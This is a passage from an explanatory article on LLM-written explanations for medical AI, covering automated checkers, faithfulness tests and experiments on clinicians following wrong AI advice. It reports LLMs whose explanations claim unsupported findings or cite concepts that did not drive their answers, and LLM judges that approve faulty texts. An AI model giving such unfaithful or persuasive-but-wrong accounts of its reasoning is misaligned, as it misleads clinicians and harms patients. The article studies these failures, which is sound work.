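| Instructions also varied with the model's confidence | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden phrases and a fixed fallback added | 0% | 0% | 100% |

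In one uncontrolled report, the LLM placed the dense tissue in a particular quadrant of the breast, suggested that the changes were benign, and raised the possibility of a follow-up. Strict prompting prevented most such claims, but nearly one report in five still failed the safety checks. In the full system, software discarded any report that contained a forbidden phrase and replaced it with fixed text, which happened for ten images (6.3%).

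The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fixed template also passed every time. The template scored 68.8% for utility against the full system's 100%, but that was a composite measure that included safety. A phrase list also catches only the wording its writers anticipated. Turab and colleagues told the LLM not to interpret the heatmap, but their sample report describes strong activation in the central-to-lower part of the breast and suggests that internal tissue patterns influenced the result. The list would also reject the true and useful sentence "This model does not look for cancer", because it contains "cancer". Finally, all the rates in the comparison are multiples of one-sixteenth, which would be an odd coincidence with 160 separate images, so there may have been fewer independent cases.

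Rejecting every statement that isn't in the input can be too strict. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge with no allowance for clinical reasoning will flag legitimate inferences as fabricated. That would be a serious problem for software that summarises consultations. The strict rule is probably right for the kidney tool, because the text only has to report what changed the estimate and the surgeon can draw the inferences.

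A second LLM can apply the rule more flexibly than a phrase list. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, tested this outside medicine, on models that predicted things like income and wine quality. Before any checking, 22% to 41% of the explanations were faulty, depending on which LLM wrote them. On texts from the best LLM writer, one checker gave the right verdict 95% of the time and another 76%. The second checker caught only nine of the 209 faulty texts. It still scored 76% because it accepted nearly everything and most of the texts were fine.

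Even the better checker accepted at least 27 faulty texts along with 713 good ones, so about 4% of the texts it approved were wrong. At 200 texts a day, the kidney tool would show surgeons seven or eight faulty ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that a checker from the same model family as the writer may miss the same errors. A hospital should use a checker from a different family and first try it on texts that specialists have already rejected. *CLExEval* (2026) describes such a test, which gives LLM judges 142 outputs that experts had failed, along with the correct diagnoses, and counts how many the judges approve. The kidney team could start with the faulty text above.

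### Changing the input

The sentence about creatinine gives the wrong number, but it correctly names creatinine as the main reason, since creatinine made the largest contribution for this patient. However, the LLM may name creatinine for every patient, because kidney warnings are usually about creatinine. To check, the developer can give the LLM a table in which creatinine contributed nothing and vancomycin contributed most. If the new text still names creatinine as the main reason, the LLM isn't using the table.

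The developer could also usefully reverse a value's sign so that it contradicts medical expectation, or delete a value to see whether the text reports it as normal. Another option is to change the patient's record and rerun the predictive model. This tests the whole system, including the code that calculates the features, but a careless edit can produce a record that no real patient could have.

Changing the input is even more useful when the adviser is an LLM, because there is no attribution table to compare the text with. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six LLMs 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each LLM chose an answer and cited clinical concepts to support it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. On average, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the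 time.

The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. It was also lower when an LLM gave the same answer to a question every time. Two LLMs chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%.

A good diagnosis often rests on several findings. A doctor who recognises appendicitis from five signs would probably still recognise it from four, while a weakly supported wrong answer changes more easily. Correct answers may therefore change less often even if their explanations are just as faithful. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept can leave other clues in place, so the 23.3% may well understate how many of the concepts mattered. Some of the low overlap between LLMs may also come from different names for the same concept.

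But the results show that accuracy, consistency and agreement are poor evidence of faithfulness. This adds to the doubts about Mannocci and colleagues' diabetes system, which uses agreement between two models as its filter.

### Reading a sample

The phrase "will most likely avoid it" correctly describes a 30% risk, so no simple rule would flag it, but a specialist would see that it might reassure a surgeon who ought to be worried. The specialist needs the attributions alongside the text, as when signing drafts.

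Suppose a specialist reads 100 randomly chosen texts and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

A clean sample of 100 therefore still allows a fault rate of about 3%, or six faulty texts a day for a tool that produces 200. To rule out a rate of 1%, the specialist would need a clean sample of

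$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

which means 299 texts, or about 300. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean texts.) At three minutes each, that is 15 hours of reading. A single fault would spoil the result, because one fault in 300 texts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the specialist notices every fault. If the specialist notices only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 3.7%.

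A random sample contains few unusual cases. If 2% of patients have no creatinine value, a sample of 100 texts will include about two for such patients, far too few to show how the LLM handles the missing value. The hospital should draw extra texts from patients with missing values or surprising attributions. It should also take a new sample whenever the developer changes the predictive model, the prompt or the LLM.

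### Faithful text about a wrong estimate

A text can report the attributions accurately and still mislead, because the attributions may describe the model poorly. Pratama and Tseng found that the overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME, another common attribution method, shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. A text based on SHAP and one based on LIME could therefore each match their own table but give different main reasons for the same prediction. In *NEURON*, small changes to a patient's data altered which features SHAP ranked highest (the average overlap was 0.75 out of 1). One precaution would be to calculate the attributions in two ways and rank the features in the text only when the results agree.

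The attributions can also accurately describe how the model reached an incorrect estimate for a patient. Under the new ward routine, for example, the sentence "The estimate is higher partly because staff ordered 12 blood tests overnight" would be true and pass every automatic check, but the estimate would be too high.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a model's predictions can be accurate without justifying the meaning an institution attaches to them. One of their examples is using healthcare spending to measure need when some people have less access to care.

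The invented kidney model could have a similar flaw. Suppose the hospital's past records show a kidney injury only if someone repeated the creatinine test after surgery. The model would then predict only the injuries that staff detect. Staff would detect more injuries in closely watched patients because those patients have more tests, which is partly why the overnight blood-test count would raise the estimate. The text would still call the result "risk of acute kidney injury", and comparing the text with the attributions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

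Whether clinicians who read a faithful text discount a wrong estimate is a separate question, and answering it takes experiments.

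## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

Such an experiment needs three records for each case: what the clinician decided alone, what the advice was, and what the clinician decided after seeing it. Some of the advice also has to be wrong, and the researchers have to know which. A test of the invented kidney tool could run like this:

1. Specialists select past surgical patients and agree on the right decision for each, such as repeating the creatinine test or continuing vancomycin.
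2. Surgeons decide what they would do for each patient without the tool.
3. Researchers plant errors in some of the outputs. They might calculate one patient's estimate from another patient's creatinine, and remove the alert for a patient who needs one.
4. The surgeons decide again after reading the output and its explanation text.
5. The researchers report accuracy before and after the advice, separately for right and wrong advice.

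The specialists have to agree on decisions rather than estimates, because a 30% estimate is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. The surgeons' unaided decisions are just as important, because without them nobody can tell how many errors the advice caused and how many the surgeons would have made anyway. Two of the best-known experiments lack data on unaided decisions.

### What an average conceals

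Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. For each one, participants chose between an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum and a normal ear. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

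| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |
| 18 with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |

Anyone who read only the first row would conclude that the advice helped. It did help on average, because right advice was six times as common as wrong advice. But on the three photographs with wrong advice, participants had given 322 right answers alone and abandoned 174 of them. Their average confidence on those photographs stayed at 3.2 out of 6, so they were no less sure of themselves while doing much worse. (The paper's count of individual decisions implies a smaller overall gain, to 70%, but it matches the figures for wrong advice.)

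### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In the most widely cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on the next step. A purported AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

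| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

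These numbers show that radiologists can be badly misled, but they don't reliably measure how often it happens. The two columns describe different mammograms, and the results include no unaided readings, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, as the three eardrum photographs certainly were. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It's hard to say whether these limitations made radiologists follow wrong advice more or less often, because frequent errors should have made them more suspicious, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

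In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS breast-screening readers assess 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a test that planted only false alarms would have missed the harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it put three marks on the image. The AI's highest suspicion score there was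 35%, and readers may have found such a low number reassuring.

### Physicians trained to question an LLM

Radiologists in these experiments had little reason to expect errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had reason to expect them, having completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both.

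The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged and 22 to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know the assignments marked the answers. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, their top choice, and sensible next steps.

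| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top-diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians' top-diagnosis score on the other three cases was about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect among those who did.

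The random assignment makes this trial the best evidence that wrong LLM advice causes worse diagnoses. Every participant had taken the training, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless; untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without an LLM, so the trial also can't show whether physicians would do better to ignore this mixture of good and bad advice entirely.

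### Sources that seem to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an LLM's natural errors instead of planted ones. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages CORA cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

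Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also give the split by right and wrong advice:

| | Decisions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

Physicians changed their answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept it 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues call this discriminating reliance, since physicians who always deferred to CORA would almost never have kept their answer in the second case.

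However, the 64.6% average combines two very different situations. When physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A passage can't really prove a wrong answer, but one that discussed the relevant disease or drug was often enough to lead physicians away from the right one.

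Those 23 cases are a small sample, and the confidence interval for the 8 who held firm runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have first decided that CORA was right and then read the passage generously. Some of the overall improvement may come from thinking about a question twice. In 6 of the 23 reversals, physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with, so advice can't be the reason for every change. Experiments that vary the explanation could test whether other kinds would have warned the physicians.

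### Whether experience protects

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to review children's records for signs of autism, with or without a tool that underlines relevant behaviour and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. But the published percentages imply only ten such decisions, with trained clinicians right in four of six and trainees in none of four. Overall accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

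The larger studies disagree about whether experience protects clinicians from wrong advice, partly because they measure protection differently. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced. In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36% after wrong suggestions, a larger drop in percentage points than in any other group. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that wrong suggestions didn't mislead these doctors, who scored higher than the other groups afterward because their accuracy had been higher to begin with.

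The conclusion comes from dividing the number of right answers that a group abandoned after wrong advice by the number it kept. This ratio was 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience and 1.4 for medical students. Hedman and colleagues treat anything above 1 as misleading, but a ratio of 0.9 still means that the experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% for the students, so experience gave some protection, but not much. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers with a median of 14 years' experience still missed far more cancers when the AI missed them.

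Experience therefore probably makes clinicians somewhat harder to mislead, mainly because their own initial answers are better. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a senior surgeon will catch the kidney tool's errors. Juniors may also have the most to gain from correct advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out, and they would lose that benefit if the hospital kept the tool from them.

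### The break-even point

Whether assistance is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose clinicians in an invented test are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. If a share $q$ of the advice is right, their accuracy with it is

$$A(q)=0.90q+0.40(1-q)$$

Setting assisted accuracy equal to the 0.75 that clinicians achieve alone gives $q=0.70$, so assistance improves accuracy only if the advice is right more than 70% of the time. With advice that is right 90% of the time, clinicians reach 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, or 85%, which is ten points above their accuracy alone and five points below the accuracy of the advice.

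Clinicians using the advice outperform both clinicians alone and the advice alone only when the advice is correct between 70% and 80% of the time. Above 80%, clinicians lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by resisting wrong advice.

In real experiments too, physicians using an AI system have been less accurate than the system alone. Chanda and colleagues' physicians reached 82.6% with a system that was right in 87.5% of their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding a reviewer makes accurate advice more accurate. These results don't justify removing the clinician, though, because someone had already examined the patient and written up the case before the test began.

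The calculation assumes that cases with right and wrong advice are equally hard, so that clinicians alone would get 75% of both right. In practice, a case that defeats the model is often hard for people too, and clinicians then have fewer right answers to lose. Without the assumption, the break-even point is

$$q^*=\frac{\text{loss from wrong advice}}{\text{gain from right advice}+\text{loss from wrong advice}}$$

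with each gain or loss measured from the clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases.

| | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even point | Break-even point if all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum photographs | 16 points | 16 points | 50% | 67% |
| Dermatology questions | 16 points | 18 points | 53% | 66% |

The assumption makes both tools look worse than they were. In other cases it could make a tool look better than it was, for example if the model was wrong about patients any surgeon would find easy.

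The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a kidney injury usually matters more than repeating a blood test. And it assumes that clinicians would respond the same way to advice that was right 70% of the time as to advice that was right 99% of the time.

### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Heavy workload may make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. *MDEF-AI* cites an experiment in which machine recommendations influenced treatment choices more as mental load increased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial that expects time pressure to make automation bias worse. The main experiments here didn't test the effect of workload, because each gave all its participants the same amount of time (30 seconds per eardrum in one, 75 minutes in the ChatGPT trial).

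Another proposal is that a run of correct advice builds trust, which carries over to wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and reading times fell as the experiment went on. The fall could reflect growing trust or practice at the task, and the experiment had no comparison group without the opening run. Participants in the eardrum study had no such run and still abandoned more than half of their correct answers, so a run of correct advice may increase deference but isn't necessary for it.

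Rare errors may also be harder to catch because people stop looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that image readers miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. It is reasonable to expect the same of errors in advice, but none of these experiments varied the error rate. Comparing the experiments wouldn't reveal much about its effect, because they also differ in task, participants and type of error.

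Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes to test another explanation, that the AI made them search less carefully. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a reduction of about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. Less searching may have contributed, but some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

The other tested explanation is that people defer to advice whatever its source. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly a misnomer, and a wrong explanation signed by a kidney physician could mislead a surgeon as much as one from a computer.

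Clinicians probably also follow wrong advice more often when it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs they find harder to verify. For example, a surgeon can check a creatinine value in seconds but can't recalculate a 30% risk.

### What better models change

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could install on its own computers but which is far from the best model available. GPT-5, itself no longer current, answered 93% of the wider set of questions correctly. More accurate models produce fewer errors for clinicians to follow, but clinicians may be worse at noticing the errors that remain. The invented test gives an idea of how the two effects compare:

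| Advice right | Clinicians right despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy | Extra errors from wrong advice, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 85% | 35 |
| 98% | 40% | 89% | 7 |
| 98% | 0% | 88% | 15 |

In the last row, clinicians follow all wrong advice, and the better model still causes fewer than half as many extra errors as the weaker one. On these numbers, fear of complacency is a bad reason to keep a less accurate model. But a hospital that relied on such clinicians to catch the last 2% of errors would have no safeguard when the kidney model went wrong for a whole ward at once, as it would under the new blood-test routine.

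Experiments haven't yet compared natural errors from weaker and stronger models on the same task, so nobody has shown that better models' errors are harder to notice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of a countermeasure, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Researchers choose clinically significant errors to plant, and a strong model's own mistakes may be subtler.

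Natural errors also become harder to study as they become rarer. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but the physician was right and the advice wrong in only 48 of them. If CORA had been right 98% of the time, the study would have included about 15 decisions with wrong advice, and the physician would already have had the right answer in perhaps eight of those. Researchers will probably have to keep planting errors, and should try to copy the mistakes that current models make.

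## Choosing an explanation that helps clinicians catch errors

Clinicians follow wrong AI advice often enough that an explanation that helped them notice the error would be useful. Two large experiments published in 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether explanations can do this. Primary care physicians in one experiment gained least from AI advice when an LLM explained it, while radiologists in the other gained most when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step.

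### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

In a study reported in the 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The article gives the same main figures for lay people as the preprint.

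The lay people decided whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a skin cancer. The physicians had the harder task of naming their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs without knowing anything else about the patient. The AI was correct on 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw.

Everyone saw the AI's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned what came with it: a confidence level alone, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction, three similar images, or a few bullet points from GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's label, right or wrong, and told it to list only reasons supporting that label.

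These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for participants who first decided alone:

| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

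Lay people gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice when the AI's prediction came with LLM text than when it came alone. Neither difference was significant separately, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM text. The quality of the text mattered little. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, lay people still gained roughly ten points more from LLM text than from equally poor heatmaps or similar images.

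In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Irregular moles do look like that, so a lay person who checked the sentence against the photograph would have become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

LLM text still gave lay people the best overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the format that lowered accuracy most when the AI was wrong.

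### Physicians with little to lose

The ranking reversed for physicians, who gained most from the bare prediction. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. That is true of this sample, but the 8.1-point gap between the bare prediction and LLM text could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for LLM text to a 4.4-point advantage.

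LLM text seemed to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Judging from the published p-values, each data point is probably one physician, with about 26 in the LLM group. If so, the correlation shows that more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but not whether each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt.

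The bigger claim is that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. But they had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases when working alone, so they had very few right answers to abandon. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If their accuracy on those cases was also 11.5%, the chance of having no right answer to lose was

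$$(1-0.115)^{2.5}\approx 0.74$$

Only about one physician in four could have been misled in a way that showed up in the results. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another suggested by the AI, even though the switch could harm a patient by leading to worse treatment.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to test whether its difficulty explained why physicians looked more resistant to the AI than lay people, who did a different task. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that all their right answers came from cases where the AI was right. This makes it less likely that the difference in tasks alone explains the physicians' apparent resistance. But the label still depends on starting accuracy. A physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a 74% chance of missing every case where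 the AI was wrong, and so would usually be labelled deferential. A student who knew less dermatology would be labelled deferential even more often, without necessarily trusting the AI more.

The adjusted difference was also small, at 6.7 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 13.0). Medical knowledge probably helps people reject bad explanations, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. A better test would use diseases that primary care physicians usually recognise.

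### Deciding before seeing the advice

The experiment also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. In half of the conditions, participants decided alone and then saw the prediction. In the other half, they saw it at the start, then were asked to reconsider after it was hidden.

Seeing the AI first made almost no difference to final accuracy (0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, both well within chance). But it raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw LLM text. In the Columbia DBMI article, Xu describes the increase among physicians as "particularly strong deference". However, the preprint's supplement reports no significant difference for physicians in any explanation group, and the measure of deference has the same weakness as in the student comparison.

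There is also an argument for showing advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Clinicians who have already settled on a diagnosis may be less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to accept a correction.

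For the hypothetical kidney tool, asking the surgeon to decide first is still sensible when there's time, even though there is little evidence that this prevents errors. One reason is that it gives the hospital a record of what the surgeon would have done alone.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their answers in their own words. One group worked without an LLM. The others received GPT-4's output, mistakes included, in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

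| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no LLM | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
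| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists who had no LLM. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

The list did worst, which is surprising because doctors routinely think in lists of possible diagnoses. GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was second on the list, but radiologists tended to choose the top one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. That could explain why radiologists missed correct diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they tended not to choose one that was second.

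The wrong diagnoses also differed between formats. GPT-4 made seven errors with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of the extra errors may have been especially convincing. The gap between 80% and 30% is large enough to take seriously, but the format may not have caused all of it.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong LLM diagnosis with a faulty explanation 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% when they saw a short answer. The short-answer rate drops to about 28% if it includes wrong diagnoses paired with a sound explanation. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the LLM's errors.

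The percentages imply 92 decisions about wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step group and 120 in the short-answer group. With so few decisions, the true effect of step-by-step reasoning could be anything from reducing how often people followed a wrong diagnosis by about 10 percentage points to increasing it by about 14. Allowing for repeated decisions by the same people would widen that range. The experiment found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, though a modest one is possible.

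More accurate advice explains some of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. That one extra correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference.

The radiologists also accepted right diagnoses more readily with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer. The biggest difference was for right diagnoses with faulty explanations, which they followed 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the short answer. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the faults should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the mistakes, or the longer explanation may have been more persuasive.

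Two further analyses point in different directions. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured step-by-step reasoning, giving radiologists about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer that they had with the short answer. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant:

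| Format | Accuracy on the matched cases |
|---|---|
| No LLM | 77.6% |
| Short answer | 89.6% |
| Step by step | 94.0% |
| List of five | 95.8% |

These cases were mostly easy. Radiologists got more than three-quarters of them right without help, which left less room for any format to stand out. Even so, the list came top once the advice was equally good. Spitzer and colleagues themselves think lists could suit more accurate LLMs.

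Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems a good way to get radiologists to use an LLM's correct answers, but there is little evidence that it keeps them from following incorrect ones.

### Why the experiments differ

The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because a true benefit of two or three points would fit both. Compared with the simplest format, LLM text changed physicians' accuracy by somewhere between −20.7 and +4.4 points in the skin experiment, and step-by-step reasoning changed radiologists' accuracy by somewhere between +0.3 and +14.2 points.

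The studies also used different baselines. In the skin experiment, the simplest format was a disease name and a confidence level. GPT-4's "short answer" to the radiologists averaged 63 words and often mentioned the findings behind the diagnosis, while the step-by-step version averaged 189. Xu and colleagues compared text with no text, and Spitzer and colleagues compared a long text with a short one.

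A more important difference is that the LLM in the skin experiment explained a label chosen by another model, while the LLM in the radiology experiment made the diagnoses itself. The skin label stayed the same whatever the format of the explanation, but asking the radiology LLM to reason aloud changed some of its diagnoses. The skin experiment is therefore the cleaner test of explanations. It is also closer to the kidney tool, where a separate model produces the estimate. The radiology experiment is a better guide to buying or configuring an LLM that makes diagnoses, because a hospital would get the better advice and the longer explanation together.

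Neither experiment gave readers much chance to see an error in the text. GPT-4V received no attributions and was instructed to write only reasons in favour of the label, so its text for a wrong label looked much like its text for a right one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may also have produced an unusually confident tone. An explanation can help a clinician catch an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could see such a difference when none of its cited passages supported its answer, and in those cases they nearly always kept their own right answers.

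### Heatmaps and a biased model

A visible clue to a model's error may not help clinicians catch it if the clue is hard to interpret. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 JAMA experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases included predictions from a deliberately biased model. Heatmaps should have helped clinicians see that the model was using the wrong evidence.

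Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions and by 9.1 points when they saw heatmaps as well, but that 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. A heatmap shows where a model's evidence came from, but the reader still has to judge whether that evidence makes sense.

Explanations in a specialist's own vocabulary may work better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The 2.8-point gain was significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A gain like this could come from dermatologists catching the AI's errors or from accepting more of its correct answers.

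### What clinicians prefer

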